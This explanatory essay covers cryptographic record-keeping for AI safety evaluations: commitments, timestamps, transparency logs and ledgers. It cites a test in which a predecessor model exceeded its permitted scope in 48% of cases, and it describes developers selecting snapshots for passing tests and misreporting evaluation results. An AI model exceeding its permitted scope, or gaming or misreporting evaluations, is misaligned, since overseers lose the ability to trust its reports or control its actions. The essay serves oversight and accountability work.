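# Decentralised ledgers for recording AI safety evaluations, and what state mandates do to them

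## What an evaluation record has to prove

An AI safety evaluation tests whether a model can do something dangerous, or tends to. A tester might ask the model for help with a biological weapon, point it at a computer network with known vulnerabilities, or give it an impossible task and see whether it breaks the rules to finish. The tester then records the model, the method and the results in an evaluation report. Companies rely on these reports when deciding whether to release a model, and regulators, customers and researchers read them afterwards. Few of those readers can repeat the test, so they mostly take the report on trust.

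A decentralised ledger is one proposal for reducing the need for that trust. Several parties each keep a copy of the record, and no single company, person or government can rewrite it, halt it or close it to new entries. If a lab recorded a fingerprint of each evaluation report on the day it finished the report, a reader years later could check that the report existed by then and had not been changed since. The reader still could not tell whether the report was true, or whether the lab had discarded a less favourable one. A legal duty to record every result might prevent such omissions, but a state that can require a ledger may also end up controlling it, which the design was meant to prevent.

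### How results reach the public

Developers run many evaluations themselves and publish the results in a system card, a long technical document released with the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse), hallucinations and deception of users, among other topics. It also covers tests by two outside bodies, the UK AI Security Institute, which is a government agency, and the evaluation group Apollo Research. A few results also appear in the launch announcement. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a new test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its permitted scope. Astra did so in 0% of cases, compared with 48% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran without the safeguards used in the public product.

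*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a meeting on verification by the safety research organisation FAR.AI, names METR, Apollo and SecureBio as evaluators outside the AI companies, and adds that such groups often have few resources and see little of how a model was developed. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), testing before release depends on access that companies grant voluntarily, so evaluators need to stay on good terms with them. In Lost Coast Outpost's *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026), Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, says she has heard the same from evaluators who hope to be invited back, and wonders what they avoid saying to make that happen. The article also covers two new California laws, one setting standards for independent verification bodies and one creating a registry of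 evaluators.

Regulators are the newest readers of evaluation records. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The EU's Code of Practice places similar obligations on its signatories, including reporting to the European Commission's AI Office on each of their most capable models. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the watchdog group the Midas Project, Gallagher objects that these rules add legal weight but let companies decide what their frameworks say and check their own compliance.

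Suppose a lab saves a snapshot of its new model, a fixed file of weights. An outside evaluator tests the snapshot on 200 hacking tasks, finds that it completes 14, and writes a report. The lab releases the model a month later. A year after the release, following an incident, a regulator opens the report. None of the three fully trusts the others. The lab will not hand over its weights, the evaluator will not hand over its private test tasks, and the regulator suspects that the lab wanted a lower count and that the evaluator wanted to be hired again. The regulator needs to know whether this is the report the evaluator wrote, when it was written, whether it concerns the model the public got, what is missing from it, and whether 14 was the right count.

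### Five ways the record can mislead

The most obvious danger is that somebody edits the results after publishing them. OpenAI did this on 3 September 2026, the day it launched Astra. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, traced the edits through archived copies of the launch post. In the first five copies, the last from 3:11 p.m., Astra's hallucination rate was 4.2%. In the copy from 5:20 p.m. it was 2%, and the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol had dropped from 12.2% to 9.4%. By the following evening both had returned to their original values. The reported score for a rival model, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, on a hard mathematics test also changed, from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%.

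OpenAI replied that scores vary by a few points with the exact model version and test set-up, and that it had made fixes so that the post gave its best estimate. That may well be right, and some of the edits favoured Anthropic, whose models gained on a healthcare test. But a reader who opened the page at six o'clock saw no sign that the numbers had been different at three, and the edits came to light only because an archive had been saving copies. Safety policies can also change without clear notice. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in 2025 that the company's version-history page did not highlight a change to an early promise. It added after publication that a marked-up PDF linked from the page did discuss the change, so a diligent reader could have found it.

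Backdating is harder to illustrate, and the example in circulation is hypothetical. In *Bitcoin-Anchored Temporal Proof for Transparency Services*, an Internet-Draft (a working document submitted to the body that sets internet standards), Fassbender (2026) imagines a lab that registers its model weights and safety evaluations. Regulators ask how they can know that the lab did not register the weights after the evaluation was public and claim an earlier date. There has been real lateness in the last two years, though, and lateness gives a lab a motive to backdate. xAI published a reasonably complete risk framework in August 2025, six months past its own deadline, as Gallagher recounts. Outsiders could see the delay because both the deadline and the document were public. For an internal test that a lab says it finished before launch, they have only the date the lab wrote on it.

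A report can also be accurate and unaltered but describe the wrong model. In February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of Gemini 3, and it scored 84.6% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-2, where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google promises in its safety framework to run fresh evaluations after a material increase in performance. When the Midas Project asked about them, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. After a second inquiry, the spokesperson said that Google had also run further tests, which had found the update safe to release. Gemini 3.1 Pro came out the following week with its own model card. Gallagher concludes that users had apparently spent seven days with an unannounced model while Google cited its predecessor's tests. Gallagher infers this from timing and scores, but a reasoning mode can raise a score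 without a new underlying model. An identifier tied to the exact weights would have settled which model users had.

The test can change as easily as the model. On ARC-AGI-3, a later benchmark in the same series, the foundation that runs it measured Astra at 99.9% with a powerful harness (the set of tools around the model) and at 63% with the standard one. Both figures are correct, but either is misleading unless the harness is reported with it. Such omissions are common. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) assembled about 100,000 published results for 5,816 models and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test.

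A developer can leave out an unfavourable result without forging anything. Researchers at the Norwegian centre CAISS found that Anthropic had stopped disclosing certain details about contaminated training data (Simula, *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). They also found safety regressions that Anthropic did report, but beneath a reassuring headline, and comparable regressions in OpenAI's documents. Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that the Astra card gives barely any detail about the hallucination test and omits even the number of test items. Without that number, nobody can tell whether the difference between 4.2% and 2% is meaningful.

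Selecting a model by its test results can mislead readers just as omitting results can. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous commentator on language models, interprets the Claude 4 system card as saying that Anthropic runs the same tests on many snapshots during training and uses the results to steer it. If the company then stops when enough tests pass, which nostalgebraist admits is a guess, the released snapshot passes because it was chosen for passing, and the pass is weaker evidence than it looks. The same problem arises when a developer enters several private versions on a public leaderboard and shows only the best. Outsiders seldom have a second measurement to compare. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs in their collection had a score from only one party. Where several organisations had reported scores, the scores differed by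 more than a 5% threshold in about half the groups.

Then there is the report that was false when its author wrote it. The nearest thing to a confession concerns capability scores and not safety tests. In 2025 Meta denied that it had boosted the scores of its Llama 4 model by publishing results from an internal version instead of the one it released. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later admitted that the company had "fudged" the results, as Forlini notes. (That makes it a case of the wrong model as well.)

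Wishful judgement may be the more common problem with safety tests. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's safety policy, has described "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because the policy would otherwise have forced a slowdown. He does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable calls under it. People also sometimes disagree about what would count as false. In the introduction to its report on GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI wrote that it was activating the safeguards for the model's risk level. On page 29 it conceded that they might not appear to meet its framework's standard, but argued that the framework's wording was ambiguous. Gallagher cites two outside critics who found nothing ambiguous in it.

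### Hashes, signatures, logs and ledgers

A hash is a short fixed-length fingerprint of a file. SHA-256, the most widely used method, turns "hello" into 64 characters beginning 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into a quite different 64 beginning 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. So if the lab changes 14 to 4 in its copy of the evaluator's report, the hash changes, and the regulator will notice if it has the original hash from a source the lab could not alter.

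A digital signature ties a file to whoever signed it. The evaluator keeps a secret number, its private key, and publishes a matching public key. It uses the private key to compute a signature for the report, and anybody can check that signature with the public key. The lab's edited copy fails the check, and the lab cannot produce a new valid signature without the private key. But a signature does not prevent the evaluator from replacing its own report. It could write a second report with the number 4, put last year's date on it, sign it and deny having written the first.

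A log is an append-only record that one operator keeps and whose past entries outsiders can check. For example, a regulator might run a log and record the hash of an evaluation report as entry 512. If the evaluator later corrects a mistake in the report, the correction becomes entry 513 and entry 512 stays unchanged. Everyone still depends on the operator to accept entries and keep the service running.

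A decentralised ledger spreads that job over several operators, who each hold a copy and add to it by agreed rules. A blockchain is the best-known kind. If the lab, the evaluator and the regulator each hold a copy and the lab tampers with entry 512 in its own, comparing it with the other two copies reveals the change.

A ledger with many copies is still centralised if one body can control everyone who keeps them. Suppose the three operators all need a licence from the same ministry. The ministry can shut them all down or order them all to drop entry 512, and the extra copies are no help. Bitcoin is the standard example of a decentralised ledger, since anybody may help to run it. In *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey of how the two fields meet, Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) report that Bitcoin has had no major outage for well over a decade. They also warn that many projects in the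 field are "decentralized in name only".

### Who proposes such records, and who doubts them

The most concrete proposal for system cards comes from *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* (2026) by Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister. Tang starts by comparing AI models with operating systems. The makers of an operating system can list the hash of every component, so two copies with the same list have the same content. AI models come with no such list, and the "Model 4.5" people use today may not be the one they use tomorrow.

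Tang's remedy has three steps. First, the developer puts a hash of each deployed snapshot into the model's public name and runs the model so that the same input always gives the same output, which lets others replay a test. Second, it makes an unalterable recording of the system-card tests inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a processor that can issue a signed statement (an attestation) about which program it ran. The recording holds complete transcripts and hashes of the inputs. Third, the developer places a copy of the exact deployed system in escrow, to be opened on a schedule fixed in advance, for instance once freely available models surpass it on every risk the developer tracks. Anyone could then check the hash and transcripts against the system itself. Until then, a cryptographic proof could show that the hashed model produced particular outputs, without revealing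 the weights.

For the lab and its regulator, the hash in the name would settle arguments like the one over Deep Think, and the sealed recording would make it hard to change 14 to 4 or drop the worst transcripts from a run. The recording would not reveal a run that the lab made elsewhere and never disclosed. Tang also does not specify who should keep the record, which matters a great deal once a government or a dominant company offers to do it. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, current secure hardware is also typically unsuited to running the largest frontier models at scale.

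Fassbender's draft has a narrower aim. It builds on a logging standard in which the operator who keeps the evidence also records when it arrived, so the draft adds an outside timestamp by placing a hash in the Bitcoin blockchain. Fassbender states that this proves existence and time, but not authorship, quality or compliance with regulations. The draft is early, and Fassbender has a stake in the method as the operator of two such services. By the draft's account, both still lack one of the checks it prescribes.

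The doubters have ties to the blockchain industry. One editor of the survey by Allen and colleagues is chief scientist at Chainlink Labs, a blockchain company, and industry partners helped pay for the work. Yet the survey lists among the field's misconceptions the idea that recording a model's history and outputs on a blockchain makes the model trustworthy. Allen and colleagues write that a blockchain provides "integrity of claims, not verification of their truth", so a false entry becomes a permanent one. They accept a more modest use, close to Tang's first step. A developer that releases its weights can publish their hash on a blockchain, and users can then confirm that they have the authentic file.

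Frontier labs do not seem to have gone even that far with their evaluation results, though they do keep change logs. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) comes with one, and Anthropic promises to log every change to its safety policy on the policy's web page and in the document itself. These logs are useful if the company is honest, but each company keeps its log on its own site, so whoever makes an edit also decides whether to list it. Anthropic has separately committed to building a prototype that signs a model's outputs to tie them to a specific set of weights. This would help show which model is running but would not change how test results are recorded.

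## Fixing a report's contents and date

When a lab keeps a change log on its own website, the lab controls the evidence. An evaluator can get stronger evidence from a hash, some random data and a date from an outside source. Take the evaluator who found that the lab's snapshot completes 14 of 200 hacking tasks. The lab will launch the model in a month. The evaluator wants to be able to prove later what the report contained and that it existed before the launch, but it cannot publish the report yet because the tasks are private and the lab has not announced the model.

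### From report to commitment

The evaluator writes a manifest, a structured list of everything the report depends on, with a hash for each item. Hashing only the report would fix its wording, but people could still argue about which files it meant by "the March snapshot" or "our standard hacking tasks".

| Item | What goes into the hash |
|---|---|
| Model | the weight files of the snapshot |
| Test set | the 200 tasks and the scoring instructions |
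| Code | the harness and the scoring script |
| Settings | tools allowed, attempts per task, time and token limits |
| Outputs | the 200 transcripts and their scores |
| Report | the finished document |

The evaluator can compute five of these hashes itself, but it never receives the weights, so it has to rely on the lab for the model's hash. The manifest should also state in plain words who made it, what it concerns and its number in the evaluator's own series. As Fassbender points out, a timestamp covers 32 bytes and doesn't show what they stand for, so the file itself must contain whatever a reader will need to know about it.

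The random data is easy to forget, but it keeps readers from working out a report's contents by hashing guesses. If the evaluator hashed a single score from 0 to 100 with one decimal place, without random data, anyone with a laptop could hash all 1,001 possible scores in well under a second and see which one matches. The number of completed tasks is even easier to guess, with 201 possible values. A long report is also vulnerable if a reader can guess most of it. A competitor who has the evaluator's usual template and knows the model's name may only need to guess the number.

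To prevent this, the evaluator puts 32 random bytes, *r*, in front of the manifest, *m*, before hashing:

*c* = SHA-256(*r* ‖ *m*)

The bars mean that the two are joined end to end. The result, *c*, is a commitment. A competitor who wants to test the guess "14" now has to try it with all 2²⁵⁶ possible values of *r*. The evaluator can't change the 14 and keep the same *c* without finding two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash. To open the commitment, the evaluator publishes *r* and *m*, and anyone can recompute *c*. Items inside the manifest can also be guessed. If a settings file has only a few dozen plausible versions and contains no random data, a reader who has the manifest but not the file can work out what the file contains.

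The evaluator then signs the commitment *c* and sends a hash of *c* and the signature together to be dated. Signing first is worthwhile because the date then covers the signature. Someone who steals the evaluator's key next year could still sign false reports, but could not give them this year's date.

Finally, the evaluator stores everything a reader will need to repeat the calculation: the files, the random data, the signature, the public key and the proof of time. It has to keep the files unchanged, because opening the report in a newer word processor and saving it again can change the hash even if every word stays the same. If the evaluator loses *r*, it can never open the commitment. Whoever checks the proof should hash the file again, as Fassbender's draft requires, and ignore any hash supplied with it.

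### Where the date comes from

The date usually comes from a timestamping authority, a company or public body that signs dates for others. Most follow RFC 3161, an internet standard from 2001. The evaluator sends the authority a hash of the report. The authority adds the time from its own clock, signs the two together and returns the result as a token. This is nearly instant, and the authority never sees the report.

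A reader who accepts the token is trusting the authority's clock, its honesty and its ability to guard its private key. An authority that wanted to help a lab could backdate a token, and it would look like any other. Fassbender notes that tokens stay valid if the authority closes down in an orderly way, but not if it revokes its certificate because the key has leaked. The reader also depends on other people to preserve the certificates needed to check the token. However, the authority is fast, and EU law presumes that the date on a qualified timestamp is accurate.

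Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta looked for a way to stop the timestamping service itself from cheating. In *How to time-stamp a digital document* (1991), they proposed that each timestamp should include the hash of the one before it. If *hₙ* is the *n*th hash that customers submit and *tₙ* is the time, the service computes, in today's terms,

*Lₙ* = SHA-256(*Lₙ₋₁* ‖ *tₙ* ‖ *hₙ*)

Inserting a new entry between numbers 500 and 501 would change every later value in the chain, and customers who hold those values could notice. The service can make such changes easier to notice by printing its latest value in a newspaper from time to time. To backdate a report to before the last printing, it would have to fit the report into the chain without changing a value that thousands of homes already have on paper. The service also has no long-term secret key for anyone to steal. A company called Surety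 began selling linked timestamps in January 1995.

Linking protects the order of entries better than it protects their recorded times. Between printings, the service can still hold entries back, reorder them or write in the wrong time, and only customers who compare their timestamps will catch it. If the service prints weekly, a sceptic should trust its dates only to within about a week. The reader also needs the links from the report's entry to the value printed in the newspaper, which is little help if the service closes without handing them over.

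OpenTimestamps, a free system that the programmer Peter Todd announced in 2016, uses the Bitcoin blockchain as its newspaper. The evaluator's software adds 16 more random bytes to the hash, hashes again and sends the result to several calendar servers, which collect such requests. (The software saves those random bytes in the proof file. They hide the original hash from the servers but not from anyone who later receives the proof, so the evaluator still needs its own *r*.)

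A calendar server does not pay for a separate Bitcoin transaction for each customer. It pairs up the hashes it has received, hashes each pair, pairs up the results and carries on until one hash is left. This structure is a Merkle tree, and the last hash is its root. With four submissions *w*, *x*, *y* and *z*, and H standing for SHA-256, the server computes

*p* = H(*w* ‖ *x*),  *q* = H(*y* ‖ *z*),  root = H(*p* ‖ *q*)

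The server can show the owner of *y* that *y* is under the root by supplying only *z* and *p*, which make up the Merkle path. The owner computes H(*y* ‖ *z*) to get *q*, then computes H(*p* ‖ *q*) and compares the result with the root. The path grows slowly with the number of submissions, reaching 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, for a million.

The server puts the 32-byte root into a Bitcoin transaction, and a miner, one of the participants who compete to extend the chain, includes the transaction in a new block. The block has its own Merkle tree covering all its transactions, and the root of that tree is in the block's 80-byte header. A path therefore leads from the evaluator's report through the calendar server's tree and the transaction to the header. The evaluator's software fetches and saves this path. To check the report, a reader needs only the evaluator's files, the saved path and the block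 headers, even if the calendar server no longer exists.

Miners occasionally abandon the newest blocks in favour of a competing branch, so Fassbender tells services to wait for six confirmations, counting the block itself as the first. The calendar server's transaction typically takes hours to reach a block. The other five confirmations then take roughly 50 minutes, because blocks arrive about every ten minutes on average. An evaluator who submits a report at noon may not have a complete proof until the evening. Until then, the evaluator has only the calendar server's promise, which Fassbender does not accept as evidence of time.

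The date is also less precise than a ten-minute interval suggests. The proof fixes the block's position in the chain exactly, but the miner sets the clock time in the header. That time must be later than the median time of the previous eleven blocks and no more than about two hours ahead of the clocks on the computers that accept the block. Block 156114's time is about two hours earlier than that of the block before it. A block's time is good enough to show that a report existed by a certain day, but it would not have helped much on the afternoon when OpenAI changed Astra's hallucination rate. The 3:11 and 5:20 versions could have ended up in the same block, whereas tokens from an authority would have distinguished them.

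The reader relies on SHA-256 and on the enormous amount of computation needed to rewrite old Bitcoin blocks, rather than on a trusted authority. A dishonest calendar server can ignore a request, but it cannot put a hash into a block mined last year. The weak point may be the reader's source of block headers. Fassbender accepts headers that the reader's own software has checked, and rejects those from a block explorer, a website that displays Bitcoin data, because the site reports a chain without proving the work behind it. Yet the checking program that Fassbender's own services publish gets its headers from a single block explorer, so under the draft's rules it can only return "unverifiable", never "valid".

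An evaluator can use more than one method, which seems sensible for a safety report. A signed token from a timestamping authority gives the time to the second, and a Bitcoin proof gives a rougher limit on how late the report could have been written, which the authority could not have faked.

### Earliest and latest dates

All these methods prove that a report existed by a certain time, but not that it was new then. An evaluator could timestamp a two-year-old report today, and the proof would be valid. This does no harm if the regulator only wants to know that testing came before launch. But a lab sometimes has a reason to make old work look recent. For example, its framework might require new tests after a major update when it only has results for the previous version.

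To set an earliest date for the manifest, the evaluator includes a value that nobody could have known sooner, such as the hash of the latest Bitcoin block or one of the random numbers that some organisations publish on a fixed schedule. If the manifest includes a value published on Monday morning and has a timestamp from Wednesday, somebody put it together between those two times.

That dates the manifest but not the test, because a lab could copy Monday's value into a manifest that lists last year's transcripts. The random value sets an earliest date for the transcripts only if it affects what happens during the test. Suppose the evaluator owns 2,000 hacking tasks and uses Monday's value to choose the 200 it will run. Transcripts for exactly those 200 are then unlikely to be older than Monday, unless somebody ran all 2,000 beforehand, which is quite possible if the test is cheap. The evaluator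 could also write the value into every prompt, but a forger can paste it into an old transcript unless the model's answer depends on it.

### Committing to every outcome

A timestamped commitment shows that somebody wrote down a result early, but not that they wrote down only one. A lab could exploit this to look as though it understood its model before an outside evaluator reported on it. If the evaluator is testing for ten dangerous abilities, each with a yes-or-no result, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations. The lab writes a file for each combination, adds random data to each file, and timestamps all 1,024 commitments. When the evaluator publishes, the lab opens the matching commitment and deletes the other files, which leaves it with genuine proof that it wrote down all ten answers in advance.

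The trick takes almost no effort. The lab can build a Merkle tree over the 1,024 commitments on its own computer and submit only the root to a calendar server. Every commitment then has a valid path to the Bitcoin block. The path for the commitment that the lab reveals contains ten extra hashes, which could come from anybody's files. The lab needs only 201 commitments to cover every possible count on the 200 hacking tasks. The trick becomes harder if each file must include supporting transcripts, because the lab then needs 1,024 different sets of them, though a company that makes language models could probably generate them.

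The remedy is to make the number of commitments public. Each lab registers one public key, signs every commitment with the matching private key, and publishes all its commitments in a numbered series. Readers accept an opened commitment only if the published value is itself the hash of the manifest, with no hash tree in between. They can then see whether the lab opened its only commitment or number 640 out of 1,024. If all combinations are equally likely, a lab that commits to *n* different guesses has an *n* in 1,024 chance of including the right one. Committing to eight guesses instead of one raises that chance from about one in a thousand to one in 128, but the lab should then expect readers to ask it to open the other seven.

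A lab might try to evade the count by signing with a second key, so somebody has to establish which key belongs to the lab. It might also sign two different commitments as number 5 and show each to a different reader. The signatures would be good evidence of cheating if the readers compared the two commitments, but numbering doesn't ensure that they will.

### Checking a redacted report

The evaluator may never be able to publish the whole report, because its private tasks lose their value once developers can train on them, and a transcript of a successful attack could help attackers. But redacting even one word changes the document's hash, so a reader who has only the public version cannot check it against the original hash.

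Hashing a report section by section lets readers check a redacted version against the full one. For a report with eight sections, the evaluator adds separate random data to each section, hashes each one and combines the eight hashes in a Merkle tree. The tree's root goes into the manifest as the report's hash. The public version leaves out section 6, which describes the tasks, and prints its hash instead. A reader hashes the other seven sections with their random data and combines the results with the printed hash to compute the root. The regulator, who has the full report, computes the root from all eight sections. If the two roots match, the public version differs from the regulator's only in the removal of section 6.

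Each section needs its own random data because some sections may be very short. If a missing section only states whether the model exceeds a danger threshold, a reader could hash both possible sentences and see which one matches the section's hash.

Readers can see where something is missing but not whether there was a good reason to remove it. An evaluator that wanted to please the lab could put every embarrassing number in the section it planned to withhold. This would be harder to excuse if the report were hashed in smaller pieces. The evaluator could hash each task's result and description separately, publish all 200 results and withhold only the descriptions. Readers could then count the 14 successes themselves.

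### When hashes and signatures weaken

People may still want to check a report long after the methods used to prove its contents and date have become unsafe. MD5 and SHA-1 were standard hash functions before researchers produced two different files with the same hash, in 2004 for MD5 and 2017 for SHA-1.

How much this damages an old timestamp depends on who is trying to cheat. A stranger who wants to replace the evaluator's 14 with a 4 must find a new file that matches an existing hash, and nobody has a practical way to do that even for MD5. A dishonest evaluator has an easier task, because they could prepare two reports with the same hash, one with 14 and one with 4, timestamp that hash and decide later which report to show. Once people can make such pairs, a new timestamp that uses the weak function no longer commits the evaluator to one report. Earlier timestamps are still good, as long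 as readers can tell that they really are earlier.

The damage is greater with signatures. Anyone who can work out an authority's private key from its public key can make tokens with any date, and no one can tell them from the authority's real ones. There may also be little warning. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes an AI-discovered attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The same post reports a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected systems in use.

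Archives deal with ageing by renewing their proofs. RFC 4998, an internet standard from 2007, describes two ways to do it. If the old token's signature is becoming unsafe, the archive gets a new token, with a stronger signature, that covers the old one. If the hash function is becoming unsafe, the archive has to hash the report itself again, because the old token refers to the report only through the weak hash. It hashes the report together with the old tokens, using a stronger function, and gets a timestamp for the result.

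Suppose the evaluator gets a token in 2026, an archive renews it in 2029 and somebody breaks the original signature scheme in 2031. A reader in 2035 starts with the newer token. It shows that the 2026 token existed by 2029, when nobody could forge one, so the 2026 token is genuine and the reader can trust its date. If the archive had waited until 2032, the renewal would show only that a token dated 2026 existed by 2032, when it could have been forged. Renewal takes little work, since an archive can put all its old tokens into one Merkle tree and timestamp the root. But somebody has to do it before the break, so they need to know roughly when the break will come.

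### The December 2026 findings

Some widely used signatures may need renewing now. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to resist quantum computers. It said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in current use. In a joint statement that Matishak and Martin (2026) reported the same day in *Feds*, the NSA and two other federal bodies said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

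Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published a joint statement on 5 December. Each company had independently found flaws in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing its unreleased models. The flaws are in the mathematics itself, so they are as old as the methods they affect. The companies say the flaws pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the US post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics. Both are nonetheless bringing forward their own move to those standards from several years away to the first half of 2027.

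The statement does not name any affected algorithm. Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that neither the companies nor the government has said whether the findings only weaken the affected standards or break them completely. The companies are also withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery, and they do not mention hash functions.

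Outsiders have been trying to work out the rest. Tsai (2026) collected early reactions in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, including one from Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed. Prince told people to worry about anything that uses RSA or elliptic curves, the two main families of older public-key methods. Shostack (2026) records in *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* that Prince soon retreated to advising people to follow the NSA's guidelines.

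The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, draws a narrower conclusion, that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. He infers this from the NSA's list of algorithms that operators should look for in their systems. The list covers every elliptic curve except two larger ones, so it includes P-256, a very common 256-bit curve. It also includes EdDSA, another family of elliptic-curve signatures, but not RSA. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less confident. The NSA's earlier guidance already called for a larger curve, P-384, or long RSA keys, so its new advice might have looked the same without any new attack.

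Google's Chrome will soon stop trusting P-256 in intermediate certificates, which vouch for the certificates of individual websites, but will still accept RSA with 2,048-bit keys there. By the usual estimates P-256 is the stronger of the two, about equal to RSA with 3,072-bit keys. Garrett (2026), a security developer who disclaims any expertise in cryptography, takes Chrome's decision in *What do we do with keys?* to suggest that P-256 is now the weaker, though by how much is unknown. The decision makes Valsorda's reading look more likely than not, but that reading is still a guess.

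If the guess is right, the evaluator should renew any token whose authority signs with a 256-bit curve. Linked timestamps and OpenTimestamps proofs are safer because they are built from hashes. In October, *(Post-Quantum) Cryptographic Right Answers* (Valsorda, 2026) described the SHA-2 family, which includes SHA-256, as "still fine". That was before the December announcements, but the NSA's list, which covers key exchange, signatures and certificates, contains no hash functions. Bitcoin does use a 256-bit curve for the signatures that owners need to spend their coins, and Garrett suspects that this curve may share the weakness. Forging those signatures would let a thief steal coins, but would not by itself let them change an old block.

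An evaluator that still exists can repair its own signatures by signing its old reports again with ML-DSA, the post-quantum signature standard that Valsorda recommends, or with P-384 or 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap. Signatures from people who have left or firms that have closed are harder to repair. A reader can trust them only if a sound timestamp shows that they existed before anyone could forge them, and Anthropic and OpenAI have dated their discoveries only to "in recent months". Such signatures are also meant to make these two companies' own evaluation reports trustworthy. Nothing suggests that either has forged a signature, or even that the weakness makes forgery affordable, but outsiders cannot check.

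The companies could have included a commitment in their statement but did not. A hash of the secret findings combined with random data would have let them prove later what they knew on 5 December, without helping an attacker or revealing when they first knew it.

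## Stopping the record-keeper from rewriting the log

Numbering a lab's commitments exposes a lab that registers every possible result, but only if all readers see the same series. Somebody therefore has to keep a public list, and whoever keeps it could drop or change entries, or show different lists to different people. The evaluator's timestamp proves that the report with 14 completed tasks existed before the launch, but a regulator who has never heard of the report won't ask for that proof.

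### How a log shows that it has only grown

A log operator arranges the entries in a Merkle tree, the structure that timestamping services use to combine their customers' hashes. In this log of eight entries, the evaluator's report is entry *f*:

```
                  root
              /          \
         abcd              efgh
        /    \            /    \
      ab      cd        ef      gh
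     /  \    /  \      /  \    /  \
    a    b  c    d    e    f  g    h
```

Each letter in the bottom row is the hash of one entry, and each label above is the hash of the two values below it, so *ef* = H(*e* ‖ *f*). The operator signs the root together with the number of entries. Readers can save this signed pair, which is the log's state.

An inclusion proof shows that the report is in the log. It is a Merkle path like the one in a timestamp, and it stays short even with a million entries. Here the path is *e*, *gh* and *abcd*, which leads from *f* to the signed root. Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, timed the check at four microseconds for a tree of 100,000 AI audit records.

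A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added to the log. Suppose the regulator saved the root when the log had six entries. At that point the root was H(*abcd* ‖ *ef*). Now there are eight entries, and the operator sends *abcd*, *ef* and *gh*. The regulator does two calculations:

old root = H(*abcd* ‖ *ef*)
new root = H(*abcd* ‖ H(*ef* ‖ *gh*))

If the results match the saved root and today's root, the first six entries are the same as before, because both calculations use the same *abcd* and *ef*. If the operator had replaced *f* with another report, *ef* would be different and the calculation would no longer produce the saved root. The regulator can check this without downloading any entries, and the proof is about as short as an inclusion proof.

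Honest operators cannot quietly repair a mistake either. In September 2025 the network company IPng retired a certificate log because a software bug had put wrong data into its tree at two of more than four million entries. IPng had to start a replacement log.

### One operator, two histories

The regulator's consistency proof compares today's log only with the log the regulator saw before, not with the logs anyone else saw. An operator can therefore keep two logs and still pass this check, as long as it only adds entries to each. *Gyokuro* (2026), a paper on private database lookups, gives the usual example from website security, in which the operator shows browsers a log that contains a fraudulent certificate and shows a log without it to the people who look for fraud.

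In the evaluator's case, log A contains the report and log B has another lab's harmless report in its place. The operator always shows A to the evaluator and B to the regulator, which is called equivocation, and every proof either of them requests is valid. The operator cannot put a report with the number 4 into log B under the evaluator's name, because it lacks the evaluator's private key, but it can hide the real report from the regulator.

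The operator risks being caught, because it has signed two different roots for the same number of entries, and anyone who obtains both can prove that it cheated. The remedies all work by getting both roots to the same person.

Readers can compare the signed roots they have received, which engineers call gossip. The evaluator emails its latest signed root to the regulator, who asks the operator for a consistency proof between that root and the regulator's own. This is practical for evaluation reports because the main readers are few and know each other. It is much harder with millions of strangers' browsers. Treitz (2026), in *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*, notes that browsers have no standard way to contact one another and that home routers and firewalls often make them hard to reach. Engineers once proposed passing the roots along through websites, but the mechanism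 has since been deprecated.

*Fortress* (Kucherenko, Chase and Ghosh, 2026) tries to use the contact lists in a messaging app instead. Each user signs the log state they saw, and the app's server passes the signed state, which it can't alter, to their contacts and their contacts' contacts. Someone who loses a phone has to meet one contact in person to get back in, and a majority of that person's other contacts then have to confirm the new key. Kucherenko and colleagues prove that users either all see the same log or obtain evidence that the server cheated, as long as the server hasn't taken over users too close together in the network. But the proof assumes that everyone is online at every step, and they don't present the system as ready to deploy.

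### Witnesses

Independent witnesses save readers from having to compare log states themselves. A witness remembers the last state it signed for each log. To get a new state signed, the operator sends it to the witness with a consistency proof. The witness checks that the new state extends the old one, signs it and keeps it in place of the old one. Readers accept a state only if enough witnesses have signed it. If the operator keeps two versions of a log, A and B, an honest witness that has signed A after the point where they diverge will never sign B, because the operator cannot produce a consistency proof from one to the other.

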